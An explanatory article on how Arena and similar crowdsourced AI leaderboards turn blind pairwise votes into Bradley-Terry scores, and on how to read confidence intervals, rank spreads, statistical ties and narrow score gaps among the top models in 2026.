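# Ties and narrow score gaps at the top of crowdsourced AI leaderboards

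## How human votes become leaderboard scores

A crowdsourced AI leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare the models' answers. The best known is Arena, a public website where a visitor types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into one score per AI model, and the leaderboard ranks the models by score.

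Small differences in score determine the order at the top. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth implies that the leader would win about 55 of every 100 votes between the two. Anyone choosing among these models needs to know what a point means and how certain the scores are, which depends on how the scores are produced.

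The site has changed its name twice. It opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, the research collective that also made the chatbot Vicuna. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the site's first ranking, which covered nine models and used 4,700 votes. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became LMArena, later turned into a company, and announced its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. Papers and news reports use all three names for one continuous leaderboard.

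### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one blind comparison. The visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models, hides their names and shows both answers side by side. A visitor who cannot choose yet may keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, but most people don't. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in its early data.

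Voters choose from four buttons. Two pick a winner, answer A or answer B, and either one records a decisive vote. The "tie" button records a tie vote, meaning that the two answers are equally good, and the "both are bad" button means that neither is acceptable. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tabulates a sample of the platform's older votes, of which 18.75% were tie votes and 17.16% were "both are bad" votes, so more than a third of the battles produced no winner.

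Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, to keep a model's reputation from influencing the judgement, according to its *FAQ*. The site ignores any vote cast after the names appear, and it then draws a new pair of models for the next prompt. Some visitors try to identify the models before voting by asking them who they are. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a language model flags these conversations, which account for under 4% of all votes, and Arena discards them. Arena also removes some of the votes on prompts that many people submit word for word, which eliminates about 10% of votes, and excludes voters whose choices look statistically random.

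Since March 2026, Arena has experimentally turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began counting the results. These battles continue the earlier conversation and tend to have longer and harder prompts. They produce no tie votes, because Arena discards the battle if the user skips the choice. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. It added a correction for each of these new biases to its scoring.

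Other platforms also use blind pairs but differ in where people vote, what choices they have or how they are recruited. The data company Scale AI runs SEAL Showdown inside its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally interrupts a conversation to compare the model in use with another, and offers the choices "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". FlagEval-Arena, which the Chinese research institute BAAI built mainly for Chinese speakers, lets voters mark a winner as better or much better, for six choices in all. The French government's arena has had a public leaderboard since November 2025, and its makers' paper, *compar:IA* (2026), advises readers to treat the positions as indicative. Prolific's *HUMAINE* uses a demographically stratified pool of more than 20,000 participants instead of relying on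 whoever visits.

### From Elo updates to a Bradley-Terry fit

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess. Each player carries a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. After the game the ratings move according to

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far a single game can move a rating. Suppose K is 10 and two models have equal ratings. The expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 5 points and the loser drops 5. A win over a much stronger opponent would bring nearly the full 10.

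This rule gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve or decline, but was a problem for AI models because the same votes in a different order gave different ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 describes the team's attempts to work around this. The team tried to find a value of K that kept the ratings steady while still letting new models climb. It then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and pooled the results, which steadied the scores but produced error margins that were too wide.

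In December 2023 the platform switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one fixed strength. LMSYS had noticed that, unlike a chess federation, it held the complete record of every battle in one place, and most of its competitors had frozen weights and so could not improve between games. It therefore did not need to update scores after each vote. A computer can instead find the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood, and the order of the votes does not affect the result. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed, but the scores became more stable and the error margins improved.

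A model may not stay fixed, because a company can change it behind its public interface without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore began to list dated versions separately. Of two GPT-4 versions it had previously grouped together, the older scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152, a gap of 49 points. LMSYS could not explain the gap. Voters may really have preferred the older version, but the crowd and its prompts may also have changed in the meantime, and the older version had never faced the newest opponents.

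Another objection is that models have uneven numbers of battles. Jason Mars and other researchers compared several rating systems and found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more accurate in those cases. Arena gives more weight to battles between rarely matched models, under a scheme it improved in July 2025. This should correct for the uneven counts, but it cannot supply the missing votes, and Arena's margins grew wider when it introduced the scheme.

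### What a gap in points means

An Arena score is a model's Bradley-Terry strength on a scale that looks like a chess rating. In the mathematics, if two models have strengths ξ₁ and ξ₂, the chance that the first beats the second is 1/(1 + e^−(ξ₁ − ξ₂)). Multiplying every strength by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant gives the familiar four-digit numbers. For a model that leads by d points, the formula becomes

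win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Lead in points (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Win chance | Expected result of 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.972 | 50.7% | 507 to 493 |
| 25 | 0.866 | 53.6% | 536 to 464 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64.0% | 640 to 360 |

On 18 November 2026, four days before the count at the start of this section, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon exactly 5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If the scores were exactly right, a person who asked both models the same sort of questions would prefer Carbon's answer about 7 more times than Argon's in 500 votes. Even with a 100-point lead, which would span far more than the top fifteen models on the same table, the weaker model would win over a third of the time.

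"Win chance" is a slight simplification, because LMSYS's fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. When the data include ties, the percentage is the leader's average score per battle, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so each platform has to choose a reference point for its scale. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and scores the other models relative to it. A score of 1,100 there therefore cannot be compared with a score of 1,500 on Arena.

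The fit can estimate the gap between two models from their battles with other models. If A leads B by 25 points and B leads C by 25, the fit puts A 50 points ahead of C, for a win chance of about 57%, even if A and C have rarely been in a battle together. This lets a few thousand votes place a new model among hundreds. But the prediction for a particular pair can be wrong if C is good at the things A does badly. Arena's fit can also include other features of a battle, which Arena uses for style control, a correction for the length and formatting of answers.

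### Why a score comes with a margin

Every score is an estimate from a sample of votes. A fair coin could plausibly land heads 58 times in 100 tosses, but 5,800 heads in 10,000 tosses would be very good evidence that the coin is biased. Similarly, when a model has few votes, luck can account for several points of its score.

The 95% confidence interval, shown on the leaderboard as a plus-or-minus figure beside the score, indicates how much luck could have affected the score. If Arena collected its votes again many times, from the same kind of people with the same kind of questions, and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would give. Arena used to compute the interval by drawing random resamples of the votes and refitting the scores on each. Since July 2025 it has used a direct formula, which gives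 very nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

More votes narrow the interval because lucky and unlucky votes increasingly cancel out. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. For a model whose opponents are about its equal and have well-known scores, the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of its votes. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, includes a table from October 2026 in which Gemini 4 Argon had 4,892 votes and a margin of ±9, where the formula gives almost 10. The "High" version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the table lists separately from the plain one, had 79,415 votes and a margin of ±3, where the formula gives 2.4. A model that entered the leaderboard with 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven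 LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets, would have a margin of about ±22, most of the distance between first and fifteenth place in November.

The interval covers only random sampling error. If the site's visitors or the topics they ask about change, scores can move by more than their margins of error even if the models stay the same.

### Two things called a tie

A tie vote is one person's judgment that neither of two answers is better. Two models are statistically tied when the data cannot reliably put their scores in order. Either kind of tie can occur without the other. LMArena uses "tied" in the statistical sense, for two models whose rank spreads overlap. A model's rank spread is the range of places it could hold given all the models' confidence intervals.

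Suppose two models meet in 1,000 battles and every voter picks a winner. If one model wins 510 votes to 490, the formula gives it a lead of about 7 points. But the 95% interval for its share of the vote runs from roughly 48% to 54%, which corresponds to anything from 15 points behind to 29 points ahead. Because that range includes zero, the models are statistically tied even though no voter called a tie.

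In another pair with 100,000 battles, 60,000 voters press "tie", 21,000 choose the first model and 19,000 choose the second. If each tie counts as half a win, the first model again scores 51% and leads by about 7 points, but the interval now runs only from about 6 to 8 points. Most voters saw no difference between the answers they read, yet there is very little doubt about which model is ahead.

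## Reading a rank when confidence intervals overlap

Arena's text leaderboard ranks models by score, so a fraction of a point can decide which model is first. Arena prints a rank spread beside each rank, giving the model's best and worst possible places. The table below shows the rank and spread for the ten highest-scoring models in the votes up to 15 November 2026. The scores, votes and spreads come from Arena, and the model names come from a report that IT之家 (2026) published the next day. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

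| Rank | Model | Maker | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,526±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,522±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,511±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
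| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | Google | 1,497±4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | Meta | 1,497±5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

In plain-text copies of the leaderboard the two ends of a spread run together, so "310" means 3 to 10.

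### Working out a rank spread by hand

Arena calculates the two ends of the spread like this:

best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval starts above the top of this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval ends above the bottom of this model's interval

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval starts above 1,536, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Only Gemini 4 Argon's interval (ending at 1,527) and Muse Wonder's (ending at 1,517) extend above 1,516, so Carbon's worst rank is 3.

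Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, has an interval of 1,501 to 1,513. Only Carbon's and Argon's intervals start above 1,513, so its best rank is 3. Eight intervals besides its own clearly end above 1,501, which would make its worst rank 9. Gemini 3.8 Flash's interval ends at 1,501 when rounded, but Arena uses unrounded figures and lists Opus 5.5's worst rank as 10, so Flash's interval must end slightly above the bottom of Opus 5.5's.

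Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder are the only models on the leaderboard whose rank spreads start at 1, so any of the three could be first. The same three can be first when Arena leaves out tie votes. Muse Wonder is only just included, because the top of its interval and the bottom of Argon's both round to 1,517. If Argon's interval had started a fraction of a point higher, Muse Wonder's best rank would have been 2.

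The spreads are less useful for comparing two particular models. LMArena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their confidence intervals don't. Carbon's spread of 1–3 and Opus 5.5's spread of 3–10 both include third place, so they count as tied, even though Carbon's whole interval lies above Opus 5.5's. Carbon would be third if Argon and Muse Wonder were both really better than it, and Opus 5.5 would be third if it were really better than Muse Wonder. Opus 5.5 wouldn't be ahead of Carbon in either case. By the spreads, Carbon is tied with seven of the other nine models in the table, but its interval overlaps with only two of theirs.

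### How the method changes the number of ties

Arena now gives each model its own rank, but it used to allow ties. In the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper, LMSYS gave each model the best rank that its confidence interval allowed, which is the left-hand end of today's rank spread. That rule would rank the top ten models in the mid-November votes 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4.

The old rule favoured models with few votes, because their confidence intervals were wider and so had higher upper ends. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th in mid-November with 1,485±10, from 3,995 votes. The same company's older Kimi K3 was 20th with 1,487±4, from 41,402 votes. Under the old rule, K3.1 Pro would have appeared as number 9 and K3 as number 11, even though K3.1 Pro's score was lower. An Alibaba model in 43rd place, also with a margin of ±10, would have appeared as number 19, ahead of eleven models that outscored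 it.

LMSYS used the rule because it came with a guarantee. If the intervals had a 95% probability of containing every model's true score at once, then with 95% probability no model's displayed rank would be worse than its true rank. According to the paper, swapping the ends of the intervals would give the opposite guarantee, that no model's displayed rank was better than its true rank. That guarantee would have been more useful to someone choosing a model.

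The new weighting of battles in July 2025 changed the confidence intervals. According to LMArena's leaderboard policy, the site shows a public model more often if it has a high score or a wide interval. To correct for this, LMArena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs, which makes the scores less certain.

Weighting opponents equally can widen a model's confidence interval, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, and wins half of each. If every vote counts the same, the 95% margin on its overall win rate is about ±3.1 percentage points. For the two opponents to count equally, each of the 100 battles needs nine times the weight of each of the 900. Luck in those 100 battles then matters much more, and the margin grows to about ±5.2 percentage points. The extra ties after Arena's change came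 entirely from this weighting, and Arena told readers to expect them, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images.

LMArena introduced the present system in the autumn of 2025. It replaced the best possible rank with a unique rank and a spread, and did not change the scores or intervals. LMArena's example had four contenders for first place: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The old rule would have ranked all four first. The new rule ranked only Gemini 2.5 Pro first, as the best estimate, and gave the other three spreads that started at 1. This removed the advantage of new models, but it also moved the warning about uncertainty into a separate column, which readers who only want to know which model is first can easily miss.

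Since September 2025, Arena has marked a new model's score "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough votes arrive after the release. In May 2026, Arena also began counting battles inside ordinary chats, which bring in more votes per day, so intervals narrow and ranks settle sooner.

The number of ties also depends on what the statistician treats as an independent observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they counted every answer as an independent observation, they could clearly tell the models apart. They then treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects a test might include, which is better for predicting how the models would do on a new subject. The intervals widened, and any of three models could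 have ranked fourth.

Arena's method treats each battle as an independent observation. But the 2024 paper counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors, so some visitors voted more than once, and two votes from one person are probably more alike than two votes from strangers. If so, the published confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow.

### Why overlap is a cautious test

Muse Wonder scored 1,511±6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,501±4. Their intervals, 1,505 to 1,517 and 1,497 to 1,505, meet at 1,505, and Arena counts them as overlapping. The votes may still separate the two models. For both to have a true score of 1,505, Muse Wonder's measured score would have to be 6 points too high and Opus 4.7's 4 points too low. Either error is possible, but both at once is much less likely.

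The way to allow for this is to work out an interval for the difference between the scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their margins combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

margin of the difference = √(first margin² + second margin²).

The margin of error on Muse Wonder's lead is √(6² + 4²) = √52, or about 7 points. The lead is 10±7 points, or roughly 3 to 17. That range excludes zero, so Muse Wonder is ahead by this test.

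Checking for overlap amounts to adding the two margins, whereas the test of the difference uses the square root of the sum of their squares. For two models with margins of ±5 points each, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10 points, but the test finds a significant difference from about 7. Whenever the intervals don't overlap, the test also finds a significant difference, so the overlap check can only be too cautious.

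According to Cumming (2008), *Inference by eye*, when two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, meaning that two equal models would show a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. The intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the score to one end of its interval) before the p-value rises to the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to a test at the 0.05 level. On a leaderboard with 95% intervals, this means shrinking both margins by about 30% before checking for overlap, which works well if they are of similar size.

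Even careful readers make the mistake. In the same November report, IT之家 covered Arena's video leaderboard, where Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored 1,540±16 and its predecessor scored 1,513±15. IT之家 treated the two as level because the 27-point gap was within a margin of 30, roughly the sum of the two models' margins. The margin of the difference is only 22, so the newer model's lead is between 5 and 49 points.

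The same test shortens the list of contenders for first place on the text leaderboard. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 11±8 points and Carbon leads it by 15±12, so Muse Wonder is not a contender. Carbon leads Argon by only 4±11 points, so the order of those two remains unknown.

These calculations assume independent errors, but Arena estimates all the scores together, so the errors are only approximately independent. A lucky win for Carbon over Argon raises one score and lowers the other, which makes the difference less certain than the formula implies. Errors that affect both scores in the same way, such as those from overestimating a shared opponent, cancel out and make the difference more certain. The overlap check gives the right answer only if the two errors are always exactly opposed, and nothing in Arena's method suggests that they come close to that. The leaderboard does not show the correlations,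 but anyone with the votes can calculate them using *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code for the scores.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) argue for building ranks from confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores, because ranks depend only on those differences. They warn that ranks inferred from each model's separate interval can be too cautious in some cases and misleading in others.

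### Why many comparisons produce false leads

Testing every pair of models for a difference can produce false leads. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, tests at the 0.05 level would still find a leader in 5% of the pairs on average, or 2.25 pairs per table. Someone who scans the top ten for a convincing gap will therefore probably find one even if the models are equally good.

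The separate intervals have the same problem. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so on a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 will miss. In simulations, LMSYS found that the intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. But a rank depends on many scores, so one large miss can make several ranks wrong.

The 2024 paper deals with this by using one joint region for all the scores in place of many separate intervals. Call the list of estimated scores ŝ and a possible list of true scores s, and let V hold the variances of the estimates and the covariances between them. The region contains every list s for which

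(ŝ − s)ᵀ V⁻¹ (ŝ − s) ≤ χ²,

where the left side measures how far the whole list is from the estimates, relative to their uncertainty. The limit χ² comes from the chi-squared distribution, and LMSYS set it so that the region has a 95% chance of containing all the true scores together. Each model's simultaneous interval is the range of values its score takes within the region. If the region does contain the truth, every ordering that LMSYS reads off from non-overlapping intervals is correct, and this is where the guarantee behind the old ranking rule came from.

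The correction makes the intervals much wider. With 10 models, each is about 2.1 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. With 50, roughly the number on the site when LMSYS wrote the paper, the factor is about 4, and with 427 it is about 11. At 427 models, a margin of ±5 would become about ±56, more than the distance from first to 50th place in mid-November. The intervals are so wide because the formula covers every weighted combination of scores, while a ranking needs only the differences between pairs. LMSYS acknowledged that a ranking technically requires the correction but found it too conservative, and published the intervals both with and without it.

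More recent methods correct the differences directly, by making the interval for each pair's difference wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain the true differences at once. The number of models clearly better than a given model then limits how high it can rank, and the number clearly worse limits how low. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, if every true difference lies inside its interval, every ordering drawn from the intervals is correct, and so are all the rank ranges.

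The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, 5% becomes 0.11% per pair, and each margin grows by a factor of about 1.66. The next table applies three tests to Muse Wonder, using the rounded scores. A test separates Muse Wonder from another model if their scores differ by more than the number in that test's column.

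| Compared with | Muse Wonder's lead | Overlap check (margins added) | Margin of the difference | Margin corrected for 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | −15 | 16 | 11.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −11 | 11 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 12 | 8.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 10 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 11 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
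| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 10 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14 | 11 | 7.8 | 13.0 |

The overlap check separates Muse Wonder only from the bottom two models, which gives it the 1–8 spread that Arena prints. The uncorrected test of the difference puts it behind both Geminis and ahead of every other model except Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, which narrows the spread to 3–5. Correcting for multiple comparisons widens it to 1–8 again. The overlap check is too cautious for a single pair, but here that caution has about the same effect as a correction for many pairs. For two models with equal margins, the check is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, the number needed to place one model among ten.

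These ten models are in the table only because they scored highest out of 427, so a stricter correction would cover all 90,951 pairs among the 427 models, not just the 45 pairs among these ten. That would multiply the margins by about 2.6, and Muse Wonder would no longer be clearly ahead of even Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Arena's spreads seem to be a fair approximation on real votes, at least for a smaller field. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, used about 140,000 battles released by Arena, kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each, and pooled tie votes with "both are bad" votes. Neuhof and Benjamini tested each model's differences from the other 44 and applied Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's that sets the strictest threshold for the strongest result and loosens it for each weaker one. Their rank ranges matched Arena's spreads for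 23 of the 45 models, including all of the top ten. Most of the other ranges were only one or two places wider. The largest shift at either end of a range was three places, as with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which went from 14–24 to 11–24.

They also tested a popular shortcut: resampling the data many times, ranking the models each time, and reporting the range of ranks each model receives. In simulated benchmarks where no two models were equal, these ranges contained the true ranks about 98% of the time. When some models were exactly equal, the figure fell to 66%. Resampling carries over chance differences in the original data, so it tends to put equal models in a definite order. That makes it a poor choice for the top of a leaderboard, where the models may be equal.

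How much correction a reader needs depends on the decision. Avelar Menendez and colleagues distinguish between a range for one model's rank and a set of ranges that must all be right together. The first is enough to judge whether a model belongs in the top five, while deciding the order of several models requires the second. A company that had narrowed its choice to Muse Wonder and Opus 4.7 before it looked at the leaderboard has only one comparison to make, so it can use the lead of 10±7 points without correction. If it noticed the gap while looking through the top ten for a winner, the fairer figure is 10±12, and the two models are statistically tied.

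## Judging how large and how firm a lead is

A lead at the top of a leaderboard can now be too small to matter, too uncertain to trust, or both. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) described the 12-point gap between Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Vicuna-13B in May 2023 as "nearly a virtual tie". In mid-November 2026, 12 points was three times the gap between first and second place, and more than the gap between fourth and tenth.

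### How the gaps narrowed

| Date | First to second | Win chance | First to tenth | Win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 87 | 62.3% | only nine models | |
| 22 May 2023 | 30 | 54.3% | 284 | 83.7% |
| Early 2025 | about 10 | 51.4% | about 71 | 60.1% |
| 15 November 2026 | 4 | 50.6% | 29 | 54.2% |

The 2023 scores are Elo ratings that predate the switch to the Bradley-Terry model, so their gaps are less exact than later ones. On the first leaderboard from LMSYS, Vicuna-13B led another open model, Koala-13B, by 87 points. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 entered a week later and took the top two places, 50 points apart, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). Two weeks after that, the gap between them was 30 points.

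The early 2025 figures are converted from percentages. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field, puts the gap between first and tenth place at 5.4% in early 2025, down from 11.9% in the previous year's edition. The gap between the top two fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. With the leader on 1,385 points, 5.4% is about 71 points and 0.7% is about 10. Percentages are a poor way to express these gaps because the zero of the Arena scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would turn the 5.4% into about 23%.

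The lead at the top seems to have widened again before it shrank. A copy of the leaderboard file on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and data, lists GPT-4 only 16 points ahead of Claude-1 in November 2023, but the 4.9% lead that Stanford HAI reports for that year would be more than 50 points on any plausible scale.

Changes in scoring also make the trend harder to interpret. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models of the top four companies span 22 points as of March 2026, down from about 97 in the previous edition. But the newer scores include style control, and the two editions give different figures even for the same month. For February 2025, the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 23 points in the older edition and by 5 in the newer one. Some of the drop from 97 to 22 may therefore come from the change in scoring. Readers can check the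 trend against the original tables in Arena's published dataset of past leaderboards.

Adding models to a leaderboard also narrows the gap between first and tenth place. In late May 2023, tenth place was just below the middle of a list of 17 models, while in November 2026 it was in the top 3% of 427. If scores followed a bell curve of constant width, going from 17 models to 427 would roughly halve the gap. The gap actually shrank by a factor of ten, so most of the narrowing needs another explanation.

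Part of the crowding comes from companies that enter several versions of one model. In early 2026 the top 15 entries came from five companies and spanned about 46 points. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1) each appeared twice with different reasoning settings, filling eight of the 15 places. In the mid-November table, Anthropic held every place from fourth to eighth, within 6 points. Two settings of one model usually score alike, and each extra entry narrows the gap between first and tenth place without any competitor catching up.

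Between March and mid-November 2026, the top 15 models moved closer together, but the gap between the leading company and its rivals widened when only each company's best model is counted. In March Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. In mid-November Google had 1,526, Meta 1,511 and Anthropic 1,507, and no fourth company had a model in the top ten. The leader's advantage over the second company had grown from 8 points to 15, and the fourth company was at least 29 points behind the leader, up from 22. Someone choosing between suppliers therefore had a clearer choice in November than in March.

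The gap between the top two models has also shrunk relative to its uncertainty. If the 27,000 votes behind the late May 2023 table had been split evenly among the 17 models, the margin of error would have been roughly ±12 points for each model's score and about ±17 for the difference between two scores. GPT-4's 30-point lead was nearly twice that ±17 margin. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon was about a third of its ±11 margin, even though the leaderboard had over 300 times as many votes by then.

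### How many votes it takes to separate two models

The number of votes needed is easiest to calculate for two models that are compared only with each other. Suppose every vote picks a winner and is independent of the others, and the leader wins a share p of n votes. The 95% margin of error on that share is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.98/√n when p is close to one half.

Near parity, each point of lead adds about 0.00144 to the win chance. This is the slope of the win-chance formula at zero, ln(10)/1,600. A lead of d points therefore puts the leader's expected share 0.00144 × d above one half, and the interval just reaches parity when

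0.98/√n = 0.00144 × d, which gives n ≈ 464,000/d².

A 4-point lead needs about 29,000 decisive votes and a 25-point lead about 740. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes.

These vote counts are optimistic because they hold only if the measured lead equals the true one. If the true lead is 4 points, the measured lead will fall below 4 by chance about half the time, and 29,000 votes will then be too few to separate the models. A tester needs about twice as many votes for an 80% chance of separating them.

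| True lead | Win chance | Votes for an even chance of separating the models | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 948,000 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 740 | 1,500 |

Real votes depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that raise the number of votes needed. In the sample of older votes described earlier, over a third of battles produced no winner, and at that rate 29,000 decisive votes would take about 45,000 battles. Repeat votes from the same people probably raise the number further. The calculation also assumes that the tester fixes the number of votes in advance. Someone who checks every day and stops as soon as the interval excludes parity will find false leads much more often than 5% of the time.

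Arena spreads each model's battles over many opponents rather than running such direct contests, so it needs more votes to separate two models. If both models play only opponents of about their own strength whose scores are already well known, each needs about 58,000 decisive votes before the margin of error on their difference falls to 4 points. The total, about 116,000 votes, is four times what a direct contest needs.

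Adding votes for only one of the models soon stops helping. Even if Carbon's mid-November margin of ±10 shrank to zero and Argon's stayed the same, the margin on Carbon's lead over Argon would still be about 5 points, too wide to confirm a 4-point lead.

### Equal, or not yet told apart

A statistical tie doesn't show that two models are equally good, since even very different models will be tied if they have too few votes. Showing that two models are practically equal requires a separate calculation, called an equivalence test.

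Before looking at the scores, the reader has to decide what gap would be too small to matter. Suppose the answer is 10 points, which means that the better model would win 514 of every 1,000 decisive votes. A company might accept that disadvantage in exchange for a lower price. The data then have to rule out, each at the 5% level, that the first model is more than 10 points ahead and that it is more than 10 points behind. Both can be ruled out when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% because each end leaves out 5%.

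The next table applies both tests to direct contests of about the sizes worked out above.

| Measured lead | Decisive votes | 95% interval | 90% interval | Shown to differ? | Shown to be equal within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 750 | −21 to 29 | −17 to 25 | no | no |
| 25 | 750 | just above 0 to 50 | 4 to 46 | yes | no |
| 4 | 30,000 | just above 0 to 8 | 1 to 7 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 30,000 | −4 to 4 | −3 to 3 | no | yes |

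A large enough sample can detect a difference that is too small to matter. A 4-point lead based on 750 votes is almost no evidence that the leading model is better, and although the same lead is real at 30,000 votes, it is still too small to matter by the 10-point standard.

The mid-November scores include examples of both kinds of tie. Claude Fable 5 had 1,504±4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503±3, so the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −3 to 5. They are equal within 10 points, and even within 6. The interval for Carbon's lead over Argon runs from about −5 to 13, which shows neither a lead nor equality within 10 points. A buyer who could tolerate a 15-point gap could treat Carbon and Argon as equal, but only if they had chosen that margin before seeing the result.

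Showing that two models are about equal can take more votes than showing that they differ. If two models are equal, a direct contest needs about 10,300 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 10 points of each other, and about 41,000 to show that they are within 5.

### How few votes can hold up a lead

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for a very small group of existing votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Confidence intervals do not measure this kind of fragility.

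Testing every possible group of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. For each vote, they estimated how much the gap between two models would change if that vote were missing. The most surprising votes have the largest effect, so a strong model's loss to a weak one matters more than its loss to a close competitor. They then deleted the most influential votes and refitted all the scores to check that the order changed, so every reversal they report is genuine. But the search can miss some groups, particularly when votes have a large effect only in combination, so a leaderboard may be fragile even if the search finds no reversal.

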